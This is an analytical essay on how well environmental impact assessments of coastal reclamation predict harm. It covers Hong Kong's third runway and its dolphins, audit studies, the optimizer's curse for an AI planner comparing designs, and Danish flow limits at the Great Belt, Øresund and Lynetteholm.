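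The assessors surveyed the dolphins for at least a year from boats, from the shore and with underwater microphones. They predicted the project would permanently remove 2.5 percent of the dolphins' habitat in Hong Kong, and rated this effect "high" before accounting for any countermeasures. They expected the disturbance from construction to be temporary and reversible.

The assessors also found that dolphins swam through the site when moving between feeding grounds to the west and others around the Brothers, a group of small islands to the east. The dolphins could pass north of the new land instead, but the assessors thought that if they didn't, fewer would reach the Brothers. With all the countermeasures in place, they predicted no significant effect on the dolphin population, either in Hong Kong or in the estuary as a whole.

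Some countermeasures changed the project itself. The designers cut the area of new land by about 20 percent, and contractors stiffened the seabed mud with cement instead of dredging it. The assessors also called for contractors to keep certain work away from dolphins and for the airport's fast ferries to slow down and take a longer route.

To compensate for the lost habitat, the government planned to create a marine park of about 2,400 hectares, 3.6 times the 672 hectares of seabed the project would take. Dolphins could already use the park's waters, so the park would give them more protection but no more room. It was planned for about 2023, about five years after most of the filling was due to finish in 2018. The new runway opened in November 2022, and the government designated the park in November 2024.

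Conservation groups had objected before the approval. WWF-Hong Kong complained in *WWF’s Submission on the Third Runway Project* (2014) that the assessors had not properly addressed the effects on dolphins and fisheries. Samuel Hung, who chaired the Hong Kong Dolphin Conservation Society and ran the government's dolphin surveys, called the assessment unacceptable in *Comments on the EIA Report* and thought it downplayed some of the harm. The society worried mainly that the new land would block a major route between feeding grounds and push the dolphins north into busy shipping lanes, according to the South China Morning Post's *Dolphins offered a 'phoney' deal over Hong Kong airport's third runway*. Opponents later went to court, partly because the plan had no immediate compensation for the lost habitat. The High Court dismissed their case, according to an article reposted by the campaign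 group Clear The Air.

### Hong Kong's third runway: the dolphins

The government estimates dolphin numbers from boat surveys. According to the Agriculture, Fisheries and Conservation Department, two observers travel along fixed lines and record the distance and direction of each group they see, and a computer program works out the likely total. The combined estimates for the four main areas come from the department's annual monitoring reports for 2021–22 and 2023–24.

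| Year | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated dolphins | 47 | 47 | 32 | 52 | 37 | 40 | 34 | 34 |

Contractors began the reclamation in 2016, and the dolphin estimate has since fallen by 13, or 28 percent. Most of the decline came earlier. Kao (2017) gives estimates of 188 for 2003, 87 for 2010–11 and 65 for 2015–16. The true decline may have been even steeper, because some early surveys left out an important feeding area off southwest Lantau, the large island beside the airport. *Indo-Pacific humpback dolphins (Sousa chinensis) in Hong Kong* suggests the early estimates may have been at least 20 percent too low.

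A single year's estimate of dolphin numbers means little. The increase from 32 in 2018 to 52 in 2019 can't have come from births, since 32 dolphins would have about one calf a year at the birth rate Chan (2024) reports. Either dolphins moved in from elsewhere in the estuary or observers happened to see more of them. In a University of Hong Kong announcement, the biologist Leszek Karczmarski objects to the idea of a "Hong Kong dolphin population", because the animals belong to the larger estuary population and cross the border freely.

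Judging the runway's effect also requires a baseline. *Threshold of long-term survival of a coastal delphinid in anthropogenically degraded environment* cites an estimate that the whole estuary's population was shrinking by about 2.5 percent a year. At that rate, the number of dolphins would have fallen from 47 in 2016 to 39 or 40 in 2023. The actual estimate for 2023 was 34. The difference of five or six is much smaller than the swings from year to year, so the counts don't show whether the forecast of no significant effect was right.

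A decline of 2.5 percent a year would have reduced the number by 39 percent between 2003 and 2023, but the estimates fell by 82 percent. Something in or near Hong Kong's waters probably added to the decline. The runway can't be the main cause, because most of the decline came before it.

Marine researchers consider the bridge from Hong Kong to Zhuhai and Macau the likely "primary stressor" on dolphin habitat, according to the South China Morning Post's *Hong Kong-Zhuhai-Macau Bridge construction likely ‘primary stressor’ on dolphin habitat* (2024). Builders started the bridge next to the airport several years before the runway. Karczmarski also calls recent conservation measures north of Lantau "nothing short of hopeless" at providing food and shelter.

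Ferries may also have contributed to the dolphins' decline. Fast services to Macau stopped in early 2020, and Marine Technology News' *Rare Dolphins Return to Hong Kong as Coronavirus Halts Ferry Traffic* (2020) reports that dolphin numbers in the area then rose by up to 30 percent. The government's estimate for all four areas fell from 52 to 37 that year, so the dolphins may have moved into the quiet ferry lanes from other parts of Hong Kong.

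Births give clearer evidence than the counts. Chan and two colleagues photographed individual dolphins over eight years, before and during two successive construction projects, apparently the bridge and the runway. Births fell almost to zero after construction began, and fewer than 46 percent of calves survived their first year. The researchers conclude that natural causes alone are unlikely to explain such low figures. They don't separate the effects of the two projects, though, and the 2014 assessors had treated the bridge's effects as another project's contribution to a combined effect.

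The Airport Authority's monitoring consultant, Mott MacDonald, gives a more favourable account. Its *Construction Phase Annual EM&A Report No.10* (2026) concludes that construction in 2025 did not harm the environment and breached none of the project's limits. By then the runway was open and little work remained at sea. The limits were for dust, noise and waste, and a result above a limit counts as a breach only if the project caused it. That rule is reasonable for dust from a neighbouring site, but it makes a record without breaches less informative where nobody can separate the possible causes, as with the dolphins.

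The consultant's surveys, reported in Mott MacDonald's *Chinese White Dolphin Monitoring Results*, recorded 124 sightings off west Lantau in 2025, nine off the northwest and none off the northeast, where the Brothers are. The assessors had warned that fewer dolphins would use the northeast if they did not take the new route. The countermeasures have not brought dolphins back there, but the dolphins' absence doesn't show that the new land blocked them, because they had been leaving since before the runway works.

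Jefferson (2026) summarizes the latest research in *New paper on the status of humpback dolphins in Hong Kong*. The main threat to the dolphins appears to be habitat loss and degradation from large engineering projects, and some evidence suggests that the estuary population is close to a critical point for recovery. Jefferson and four co-authors still think the chances of saving it are promising because it remains fairly large.

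### Palm Jumeirah

Palm Jumeirah, begun in Dubai in 2001, is a palm-shaped island of sand inside a long curved breakwater. The designers planned the breakwater as an unbroken barrier, but added two gaps after finding that the tide would not refresh the water between the palm's fronds. The water still moves less freely than it would without the breakwater. The island also changed the waves and currents that carry sand along the coast, so some nearby beaches have eroded while sand has collected elsewhere. Corals and reef fish have settled on Dubai's breakwaters, but these communities differ from those on natural reefs and do not replace the life of the sandy seabed under the fill.

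### Numbers for the water, words for the dolphins

The Hong Kong assessors used a computer model to predict that the new land would change the water's salinity by at most 2 percent and its dissolved oxygen by at most 0.1 milligrams per litre. They also calculated that air pollution from the expanded airport would add at most 1.14 in 100,000 to the risk of cancer. For the dolphins, they measured the lost habitat in hectares but graded the consequences as insignificant, low, moderate or high.

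The engineers at Kansai were wrong by metres, but they had given a number, so anyone who surveyed the island could see the error and correct for it. A prediction of "no significant effect" is much harder to test, because it doesn't specify how many dolphins Hong Kong would have to lose before the effect became significant. Such wording can also change when the figures don't. The Agriculture, Fisheries and Conservation Department estimated 34 dolphins in both its 2022–23 report and the next year's, but the first describes the declines north of Lantau as "large and appalling" and the second only as "large".

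The assessors had some excuse. Engineers can test clay in a laboratory and put the results into an equation, but there is no comparable equation for dolphins. *Influences of natural and anthropogenic habitat variables on Indo-Pacific humpback dolphins* (Jefferson, Becker and Huang, 2023) says that the effect of particular habitat features on the animals' movements and density is "not adequately understood". The assessors could still have given a wide range, such as 30 to 55 dolphins in 2023, and stated the assumptions behind it, so that monitoring could show whether they were right.

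An AI planner needs a number to subtract from a score, so somebody would have to convert "moderate" into one. The easiest substitute is the share of habitat lost. If the penalty covered only the dolphins, a weight of 60 would take 1.5 points off the runway's score for the loss of 2.5 percent of their habitat. Attributing the whole decline since 2016 to the runway would take off about 17. The lower figure assumes that dolphins use every part of their range equally and that building affects only the water it replaces. The higher one leaves out the bridge, the ferries and the decline across the estuary. The two figures differ by about 15 points, nearly twice the gap between the best and worst of the three designs in the bay example at the same weight.

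## How often predictions prove right, and why they miss

Researchers studied Shihwa, Saemangeum and the Hong Kong runway largely because people feared or had already seen serious harm there, so these projects are a poor guide to how often assessments are right. Audits, which compare each prediction written before a set of projects with what happened, are a better guide. Only a handful of audits exist, and their results are mixed, according to *Dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment*, a page from EIANZ, the professional body for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand.

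### What the audits found

Wood, Dipper and Jones (2000), in *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, examined 865 predictions from 28 British projects that had received planning permission. They visited sites, interviewed people and read documents. They could check 488 of the predictions, and graded 383 accurate or nearly accurate and 105 inaccurate. They found only six effects that nobody had predicted.

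Almost four in five is a good record, but it leaves out 377 predictions that the researchers couldn't check, mainly because of missing data, vague or ambiguous wording, and timing. Depending on how many of those were right, the share of all predictions that proved right could be anywhere from 44 to 88 percent. The unchecked predictions therefore add more doubt than the 105 known errors. They may also be less accurate than average, since slow effects and effects on wildlife are probably harder both to predict and to measure than noise or traffic.

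The average also gives every prediction equal weight. The 105 errors come to nearly four per project, but four wrong predictions about traffic may matter less than one about a fishery.

R. C. Buckley's 1991 audit of 181 Australian impact statements found their predictions less than 50 percent accurate, according to Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Who's assessing the assessments*. That figure measures how close the predictions came to the actual effects, not the share that proved right. Buckley scored numerical predictions by the ratio between the predicted and the actual effect, so a forecast of 10 hectares of damage where 20 occurred was 50 percent accurate. The British figure measures something different, so the less favourable Australian figure doesn't show that British assessors were better.

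The audit closest to reclamation covers artificial waterways in Western Australia. Bailey, Hobbs and Saunders (1992), in *Environmental auditing*, checked separately whether the predictions came true and whether the conditions of each approval were carried out and enforced. They found both results encouraging, but couldn't follow up many of the predictions because monitoring data were missing. Checking both is useful because a correct prediction doesn't help if nobody acts on it. At Shihwa, for example, the assessors foresaw the sewage problem, but the government closed the dike without meeting their conditions.

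Some audits use an easier test. *A Retrospective View of the Quality of the Fauna Component* (Read, 1994) compared the wildlife section of the impact statement for Olympic Dam, an Australian mine, with ten years of later monitoring. The statement had listed or predicted more than 95 percent of the amphibian, reptile and bird species that researchers recorded there, but it did less well on mammals, which were sparse. This comparison tested how well the statement identified the species at the site, not how well it predicted the mine's effects on them.

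Molefe, in *Effective Impact Prediction*, studied two power stations and a pumped-storage scheme in South Africa, using audit reports, interviews and aerial photographs from as late as 2016. Molefe counted a prediction as accurate if the effect occurred, and 85 percent were. The assessors had failed to predict 9 percent of the effects that occurred. Molefe suspects that they listed many effects to reduce the risk of leaving one out. The projects were still under way, so the audit couldn't check predictions of effects that take decades to appear.

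On this evidence, assessors usually identify the right effects but often misjudge their size, which matters most for an impact penalty. EIANZ draws the same conclusion about assessors' accuracy from the studies.

### Why predictions miss

Studies omit some effects entirely. Such omissions were rare in the British and South African audits, and Molefe thought the omitted effects were minor and temporary. About half concerned water or air. But auditors can count only the effects that someone has noticed. An auditor who visited only Saemangeum, for example, would have missed the extra shellfish digging in the next estuary. US law also lets agencies leave out the effects of separate projects.

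An assessment can also be right about the approved plan but miss the actual effects because the plan later changes, as it did at Saemangeum when the government gave up on using most of the land for farming.

Much of the pollution that damages a bay comes from elsewhere. Shihwa's planners underestimated how fast the neighbouring cities would grow. Peel-Harvey Catchment Council's *Balancing estuarine and societal health in a changing environment* (2021), a summary of research in Western Australia, examines how an estuary's health is linked to its catchment, the area that drains into it. It describes an estuary with a history of "fundamental ecosystem shifts". Assessors who assume that today's inflow won't change will miss the effect of development upstream.

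Small losses from many projects can add up to a large one. If ten projects in a row each remove 5 percent of the remaining feeding ground, assessors can call each loss minor, but together the projects remove about 40 percent. Auditing projects one at a time also works badly when their effects overlap, as with the two construction projects that coincided with the fall in Hong Kong's dolphin births.

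Ecosystems can also change abruptly once they pass a threshold. Extra sewage may lower the oxygen in deep water for years without killing much, until the oxygen runs out and the seabed animals die. A forecast that extends the early trend will then greatly underestimate the damage. The great knots displaced from Saemangeum may be another example, since they seemed to settle in the Geum estuary for a year before their numbers there collapsed.

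Vague wording, such as the forecast of "no significant effect" on Hong Kong's dolphins, hides errors, so assessors can't learn from them. EIANZ reports that assessors still tend not to state their uncertainty, partly because they want to look confident and avoid being challenged.

Developers often pay for the assessment of their own projects, which gives assessors a reason to play down harm. There is less evidence that this distorts predictions than there is for the other causes, because none of the audit results above separates paid consultants from independent ones. EIANZ mentions conscious and unconscious bias in the choice of models and assumptions. Lincoln Smith (1991), in *Environmental impact assessment*, lists the developer's attitude among the influences on how scientists study a site. Governments can also put pressure on assessors. INTOSAI WGEA's *Environmental Impact Assessment*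 (2016), based partly on a survey of national audit offices, reports that fear of holding back economic development has sometimes hampered assessments, particularly in Asia and Africa. At Saemangeum, the government was both the developer and the forecaster. Molefe's assessors seem to have overstated harm instead, perhaps because listing an extra minor effect makes little difference to a developer.

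The lack of monitoring may be the most damaging cause, because it makes the others hard to correct. Lincoln Smith found that scientists mostly predict effects on aquatic life without ever testing the predictions. The ecologist Joanne Treweek, quoted in Canadian Consulting Engineer, says the lack of monitoring "has greatly hampered the development of predictive methods". Mining has the same problem. *The reliability of predictions in Environmental Impact Statements*, from the campaign group Earthworks, compares predicted and actual water quality at American hardrock mines. As far as its researchers knew, nobody had done this systematically before for mines in any country.

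### Better designs from poor forecasts

Defenders of environmental assessment reply that its main purpose is to improve projects. INTOSAI WGEA describes assessment as a way to find and reduce harm early in the design, which can also avoid later cleanup costs. Hong Kong's designers made the runway site smaller and Dubai's put gaps in the Palm Jumeirah breakwater, and neither change required an accurate forecast of the harm.

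A prediction can turn out false because it led people to prevent the effect. If an assessor predicts that a channel will stagnate and the engineers widen it, the water stays fresh, and an auditor who checks only whether the effect occurred will record an error. This may explain some of the 15 percent of predictions judged inaccurate in South Africa.

The defence is weaker for an AI planner that ranks designs by score. An engineer who reads that a dike "may affect shorebirds" can ask how and then move the dike, but the planner needs a number to subtract from the design's score. Rough numbers are enough when designs differ as widely as the closed dike and the island in the bay example, because only a very bad forecast would reverse their ranking. But when a planner compares thousands of similar designs, much smaller errors can mislead it.

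### How searching more designs makes the forecast worse

Suppose the errors in a planner's forecasts of harm average zero, and the planner picks the design with the lowest forecast. A design is more likely to be picked if its forecast understates the harm, so the forecast for the chosen design is too low on average. The decision researchers James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006.

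*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that also applies to harm if the signs are reversed. Call the planner's choice A and the truly least harmful design B. A's forecast harm is no higher than B's, because the planner picked A. A's true harm is no lower than B's, because B is the least harmful. A's forecast minus its true harm is therefore no higher than the same difference for B. If the forecasts are unbiased, that difference averages zero for B, because the forecasts don't affect which design is B. It therefore averages zero or less for A, which means that A's forecast, on average, either matches or understates its true harm.

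The size of the effect is easiest to calculate when all the designs are equally harmful and the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution (the bell curve):

average understatement = σ · *n* ∫ *x* φ(*x*) Φ(*x*)ⁿ⁻¹ d*x*

Here *n* is the number of designs and σ is the standard error, the typical size of a forecast's error. φ(*x*) is the height of the standard bell curve at *x*, and Φ(*x*) is the share of the area under that curve to the left of *x*. The table applies the formula to a bay where every design's true average loss is 0.4, like that of the dike with wide openings, and the standard error is 0.1.

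| Designs compared | Understatement, in standard errors | Forecast loss of the winner | Points missing from its penalty at a weight of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.25 | 9 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.15 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.08 | 19 |

The winner of a search of 1,000 designs looks less harmful than the offshore island but does three times as much harm. Even with only ten designs, the missing 9 points exceed the 8-point gap between the best and worst of the three original designs at this weight.

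The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the choice of design need not be bad. When all the designs are equally harmful, picking any of them does the same damage. The error matters when a government uses the forecast for the chosen design to decide whether to build at all, or to tell fishers how much of their catch will remain.

The optimizer's curse is worst when all the designs would do equal harm. If one is clearly milder than the rest, the planner will usually choose it even without a lucky error in its estimate. Smith and Winkler simulated three options with evenly spaced true values. The average error was 0.85 standard errors when the options were identical, 0.54 when they were one standard error apart and 0.21 when they were two apart. They first published 0.22 and 0.05 for the last two cases, then revised them in *Correction to: The Optimizer's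 Curse* (2007) after a consultant led them to a mistake in the simulation. The curse therefore fades more slowly as the options diverge than the original paper indicated.

A planner that picks the design with the lowest predicted harm tends to pick one whose harm was underestimated, but this bias is weaker when the designs' forecasts share errors. Suppose two designs are equally harmful, and each forecast is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75 percent chance that at least one forecast is too low, and the planner will pick a design with such a forecast. If both forecasts come from the same tide model and always err together, the chance is only 50 percent, and choosing between the designs adds no bias. But both forecasts may then be too low, and comparing them won't reveal the error.

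The standard correction moves each forecast towards the average for similar projects, and moves uncertain forecasts further:

revised forecast = μ + *b* · (*y* − μ), with *b* = τ² / (τ² + *s*²)

The original forecast is *y*, and *s* is its standard error. The average true harm of comparable designs is μ, and τ measures how widely their true harms vary. Suppose μ is 0.4 and τ is 0.1. A conventional dike with a forecast loss of 0.2 and a standard error of 0.05 has a *b* of 0.8, so its revised loss is 0.24. A novel design has a lower forecast loss of 0.1, but its standard error is 0.2, so its *b* is 0.2 and its revised loss is 0.34. The conventional dike now ranks first. If both forecasts had the same standard error, the correction would raise both losses but leave their order unchanged.

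According to *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, adjusting estimates properly requires knowing how uncertain they are and how much the true values vary. Ben-Haim asks where anyone would get these distributions. Technology companies can get them from their own experiments. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) tested a version of the correction at Meta, where it reduced the bias more than existing methods did. *SAGE* (2026) applies the same idea to an AI system that improves prompts, and treats the system's apparent gain of 29.4 percent as too optimistic. Reclamation has far fewer past projects to draw on, and for many of them nobody measured the results. An average taken from closed dikes could also make a new, milder design look worse than it is.

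The best correction also depends on whether the goal is to find the best option or to estimate how good the chosen one is, a distinction *Valuing Winners* (2026) draws. A government needs to do both. For the estimate, it could have a second team forecast only the winning design, using the team's own data and model. Because that forecast played no part in the choice, the search doesn't bias it, though it can still be wrong for any of the other reasons.

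### What better prediction by AI could fix

AI models are already good at the calculations. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 436 problems about the atmosphere from 13 textbooks. The models had to answer by writing a program, and an answer counted as correct if it was within 5 percent of the true value. The best model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, got 97.6 percent right, and newer models would probably do better.

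Even the strongest models still did poorly when a problem's conditions ruled out the familiar method. They tended to use it anyway, sometimes after explicit instructions not to. This is a concern for planning in a bay. For example, a formula for mixing in an open bay may fail behind a dike, where fresh water can sit on top of salt water. Ran and colleagues conclude that expert judgment is still needed to fit the method to the site.

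Tests of AI models on environmental reviews have mostly measured reading and writing. *Benchmarking LLMs for Environmental Review and Permitting* (Meyur, Phan and colleagues, 2024) tested five models on 1,590 questions about nine impact statements. The models did best when given the exact passage containing the answer, and worse when given a whole document, some nearly 900 pages long. Newer models handle long documents better. A more recent drafting test by Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used tasks from published statements across 19 agencies, according to *PNNL, OpenAI team up on AI tool for federal permitting* in Tri-Cities Business News. In both tests, a model could score well by accurately reporting a forecast that later proved wrong.

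A direct test would give a model only what the assessors of an old project knew, then compare its forecast with later monitoring. Famous cases such as Saemangeum would be unsuitable because a current model's training data probably includes their outcomes. Unpublished monitoring records from ordinary ports would work better, if enough exist. Until someone runs such tests, the possible benefits in the table are reasonable expectations that haven't been measured.

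| Cause | What AI could improve | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Effects never in scope | Search past studies for effects the assessors left out | Effects nobody has recorded, and officials who decline to study the others |
| Change of use after approval | Forecast the harm of several possible uses | Later governments can choose a use nobody considered |
| Pollution from outside | Model rivers, farms and growing cities together | The builder may have no power to reduce it |
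| Many projects adding up | Calculate the combined effect of all known projects | Future projects, and the lack of anyone responsible for the total |
| Thresholds | Look for warning signs in records from many bays | Thresholds that no monitored bay has crossed |
| Vague wording | Replace words with numbers and ranges | Agencies must insist on a testable prediction |
| Assessors paid by the developer | Let regulators and opponents afford their own forecasts | The developer may still control the site data |
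| No monitoring | Count birds in photographs and watch sensors cheaply | Someone must pay for the measurements and start before construction |

AI should help most with outside pollution and combined effects, where much of the difficulty is the amount of calculation. It can do much less about a change of government policy or a survey that nobody carried out.

Faster forecasts also encourage planners to compare more designs, which strengthens the optimizer's curse. Suppose AI halves the standard error in the bay from 0.1 to 0.05, and the planner uses the faster forecasts to compare 1,000 equally harmful designs instead of 10. The forecast harm of the winning design would then be too low by an average of 0.162, compared with 0.154 before.

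## Fixed numerical limits: the Øresund link and Lynetteholm

A planner with an impact penalty will accept any amount of harm if the benefit is large enough. In the bay example, at a penalty weight of 60, the dike with wide openings beats the closed dike by eight points. If a shipping company offered enough for a harbour without tides to raise the closed dike's benefit by nine points, the planner would switch to the closed dike, and the bay would lose 80 percent of its fishery. Under a fixed limit of 0.2 on the average loss, the planner could only build the island or build nothing, however much the closed dike was worth.

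The simplest version limits the expected harm:

highest *r* such that E[*h*] ≤ *L*

Here *r* is the net benefit, *h* is the harm, *L* is the limit and E is the average over everything the forecasters are unsure of. A version that is usually stricter, called a chance constraint, limits the probability of exceeding *L*:

highest *r* such that P(*h* > *L*) ≤ ε

ε is the largest acceptable chance of a breach, such as 5 percent. If forecast errors follow a normal distribution with standard error σ, a 5 percent limit means that the forecast plus 1.64σ must not exceed *L*.

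The island passes the test of expected harm because its forecast loss of 0.133 is below the limit of 0.2. But the forecast has a standard error of 0.1, so there is a 25 percent chance that the true loss is above 0.2. The island therefore fails the chance constraint, and the planner builds nothing. The island would pass only if better forecasting reduced the standard error to about 0.04, which gives the developer a reason to pay for it. However, a chance constraint doesn't account for how far a project might exceed the limit, so a design with a 4 percent chance of killing everything in the bay would pass.

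### The Great Belt: no change in the flow

Denmark applied a fixed limit to two large crossings of the straits that connect the Baltic Sea to the North Sea. The largest of the three straits is the Great Belt, which is about 18 kilometres wide. When parliament approved a road and rail link across it, the law required that "the water flow through the Great Belt shall remain unchanged". Møller and Hansen, two engineers who worked on the problem, call this wording somewhat imprecise in their 1990 paper *The Great Belt Link*. They took it to mean that the link must change neither the amount of water passing through the strait nor the Baltic's salt balance.

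The Baltic depends on these straits for its salt and for much of the oxygen in its deep water. *Independent review of the Hydrodynamic Studies on the impact of Lynetteholm* (Deltares, 2022) gives the yearly flows as about 1,180 cubic kilometres in and 1,660 out. The incoming water is saltier, and each year it brings in almost a fifth as much salt as the whole Baltic holds. Large inflows of salty, oxygen-rich water come only about once a decade. Water stays in the Baltic for about 30 years, so a change in the straits would take longer than that to show its full effect.

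A small obstruction matters because the straits offer so little resistance to flow. Møller and Hansen note that a sea-level difference of only 20 to 60 centimetres over 300 kilometres goes with a flow of 100,000 cubic metres per second. Bridge piers there must also be thick enough to withstand ships and ice. The Great Belt link crosses the narrowest part of that strait, which carries 60 to 70 percent of the salt entering the Baltic.

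Causeways blocked more water than suspension bridges or tunnels but were cheaper, so a planner told only to minimize cost would have used as many as it could. The engineers allowed them only where the water was less than six metres deep. They then cancelled the remaining blockage through compensation dredging, which means deepening the seabed elsewhere in the strait.

To work out how much to dredge, they simulated the flow without the link, *Q*₀, and with it, *Q*₁, and calculated the deviation:

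deviation = ∫ |*Q*₀ − *Q*₁| d*t* / ∫ |*Q*₀| d*t*

The integrals add up the flow over the whole simulated period. The engineers marked out an area to dredge on a reef east of the island of Sprogø, deepened it step by step in the model and recalculated the deviation each time. The depth with the smallest deviation was the "zero solution". They chose the reef because dredging there had a large effect on the flow and builders could use the dredged material in the causeways. A two-layer model let them check both the salty bottom water and the fresher water above it.

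The engineers also calculated how an error in the dredging volume would affect the Baltic. Without dredging, the link would have raised the resistance to flow by 5 percent and lowered the salinity of the Baltic's surface water from 7.00 to 6.79 parts per thousand. They put the error at less than 10 percent, which would leave the salinity between 6.98 and 7.02. They compared the model with measurements in the strait before dredging began, and planned to do so again when two thirds of the dredging was complete and they could still adjust the rest.

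Compensation dredging is a useful kind of offsetting because it cancels a side effect without undoing the project's purpose. For the Great Belt, it also required a lot of extra dredging. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Towards a Cleaner Marine Environment* puts the total at about 18 million cubic metres, of which about 8 million was for the zero solution.

### The Øresund link: a tolerance smaller than the uncertainty

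The Øresund is the strait between Copenhagen and the Swedish city of Malmö. Denmark and Sweden agreed in 1991 to cross it with a tunnel, an artificial island called Peberholm and a bridge. According to EcoShape's *Governance for sustainability*, the two main environmental concerns were the flow of water and salt into the Baltic and the sediment that would escape during construction. An international panel of experts advised both governments on how to prevent harm.

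The Øresund link again had to have no effect on the flow, this time within a stated tolerance. Christensen (2021), in *Additional comments on the Esbo consultation responses*, reports that the calculated blocking had to be less than 0.1 percent, with an uncertainty of ±0.25 percentage points at 95 percent confidence. Christensen works for DHI, the Danish institute that modelled the flow for all the projects described here. The zero solution required about 1.5 million of the 7.5 million cubic metres of dredging.

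The tolerance was therefore smaller than the uncertainty. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a design with a calculated blocking of exactly zero still had a 22 percent chance of actually blocking more than 0.1 percent. To be 95 percent sure of staying below that limit, the engineers would have had to dredge until the model showed 0.11 percent more flow than before the link, but the rule required no change, and an increase in flow is also a change. The Øresund rule limited the best estimate, as in the expected-harm version, and would have been very hard to meet as a chance constraint.

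Nobody can check such a limit by measuring the strait afterwards. Deltares found that in DHI's simulation of 2018, the net flow out through the Øresund was 35 percent above the long-term average. A change of 0.1 percent would be invisible among natural variations of that size, so engineers have to calculate the blocking. An AI planner that compares many designs using one model tends to pick a design whose blocking the model underestimates (the optimizer's curse), so someone else should also check the chosen design with a different model.

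### The spill limit and feedback monitoring

Dredgers spill some of what they dig up, and the sediment can smother mussels and block the light that eelgrass needs, leaving eider ducks with less food. The Øresund builders were allowed to spill at most 5 percent of the dredged material. Gray (2006), in *Minimizing Environmental Impacts of a Major Construction*, says this was one fifth of what construction companies usually accept on such a project, which would make the usual figure about 25 percent. If the limit is applied by volume to all 7.5 million cubic metres, it allowed a spill of about 375,000 cubic metres.

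Unlike blocking, spill can be measured while the work is going on. That made feedback monitoring possible, in which managers compare measurements with the limits and change the work before it breaches them. According to EcoShape, the aim at the Øresund was to step in as early as possible whenever the work risked exceeding an environmental norm.

Suppose contractors have dredged 3 million cubic metres and spilled 6 percent of it, or 180,000 cubic metres. The limit allows them to spill another 195,000 while dredging the remaining 4.5 million, or 4.3 percent. Because the managers add up the spill during the work rather than at the end, they can still slow the dredgers, change the equipment or avoid days with strong currents to stay within the limit.

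Christensen describes a more detailed system, proposed for dumping a later project's mud in Køge Bay, south of Copenhagen. Four stations would measure how cloudy the water was. One would record natural conditions, one would stand just inside a protected area on the Swedish side, and two would lie along the main currents. A model would forecast the spread of each planned load over the next two to five days, so that managers could postpone loads likely to spread too far. An adjustable penalty weight could also work for decisions like these, which are small and have effects that can be measured quickly.

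The Øresund builders met the 5 percent limit, according to the Danish Environmental Protection Agency. Eelgrass and mussels declined slightly but had recovered by the time the bridge opened. Fewer eiders bred on the nearby island of Saltholm during construction, and bird numbers later returned to normal. Gray reports that conditions were back to normal three years after completion and credits the strict requirements. Cutting the spill to a fifth plausibly made a difference, though there is no second link built under the usual limit for comparison.

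The evidence about the Baltic is weaker. Christensen says that 20 years after opening, the link had not significantly affected conditions south of the Drogden Sill, the shallowest part of the Øresund. The zero solution was meant to achieve this, but natural variation would have hidden a small failure.

### Lynetteholm: a blockage without compensation

Lynetteholm is a new peninsula of about 275 hectares off Copenhagen. It is meant to protect the city from storm surges, hold surplus soil from building sites, and eventually house at least 35,000 people. By & Havn, a company owned by the city and the Danish state, is the developer. The peninsula closes off Kongedybet, the smaller of two channels leading to the Drogden Sill from the north.

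DHI calculated the blocking with a slightly different formula from the one used at the Great Belt:

blocking = Σ(|*Q*_B| − |*Q*_L|) / Σ|*Q*_B|

*Q*_B is the flow without the peninsula, *Q*_L is the flow with it, and the sums cover all of 2018. (DHI put the two flows the other way round, so its figures are negative.) In this formula, extra flow at one time can cancel reduced flow at another, whereas the Great Belt formula counts both as deviations.

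The calculated blocking was 0.19 ± 0.12 percent for a plain design and 0.24 ± 0.12 percent for one with a landscaped coast. The landscaped design reduces the average flow over the sill by about 72 cubic metres per second, out of 29,652. The percentage would be larger if measured only west of Peberholm, where the flow falls by 1.2 percent. Some of that water goes round the other side of the island, where the flow rises by 0.3 percent.

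### Does so small an effect break the rule?

That depends partly on whether a rule applied. Denmark had imposed the zero solution on each of the two links separately. Deltares, a Dutch research institute, reviewed DHI's work after Sweden and Denmark had agreed on the scope. It did not say whether the blocking was acceptable, because it noted that there was no formal criterion for judging cross-border effects of this kind.

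The review found the estimates of 0.19 and 0.24 percent realistic but rejected the uncertainty of 0.12. DHI had obtained that figure by halving the Øresund link's 0.25, reasoning that Lynetteholm would block about half as much as the link would have without dredging. A smaller effect doesn't make a model proportionally more accurate, and Deltares thought 0.25 more reasonable. The estimate stayed the same. Resonans' *As Lynetteholm takes shape, questions remain over its environmental impact* reports that the review raised it to 0.5 percent, but that figure is roughly the upper end of the wider range.

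Deltares also pointed out a circular assumption in DHI's model. The model covers only the Øresund and keeps conditions at its edges the same with and without the peninsula. This is strictly valid only if the peninsula's effect is negligible, which is what the model was meant to determine. DHI also had not compared the modelled currents with measurements, though the total flows agreed reasonably well with published figures.

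Christensen's main defence of the project is that its blocking is no larger than the uncertainty accepted for the Øresund link. But that uncertainty, 0.25, was the possible error in the calculation, not an allowance for blocking. If it were an allowance, a developer with a less accurate model could block more of the strait. Deltares suggested stating the probability that Lynetteholm does worse than the old requirement, but did not calculate it. The table gives a simple version, the chance that the true blocking exceeds 0.1 percent, assuming normally distributed errors.

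| Design | Calculated blocking | Chance of exceeding 0.1%, uncertainty ±0.12 | Chance of exceeding 0.1%, uncertainty ±0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact zero solution | 0% | 5% | 22% |
| Lynetteholm, plain | 0.19% | 93% | 76% |
| Lynetteholm, landscaped coast | 0.24% | 99% | 86% |

By the standard of the Øresund link, Lynetteholm would probably fail. DHI's narrower range makes the failure more certain.

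Christensen also argues that the Øresund link's good record shows Lynetteholm will be harmless. But the link had compensation dredging and Lynetteholm has none, so the link's record can't show what an uncompensated blockage of 0.24 percent would do.

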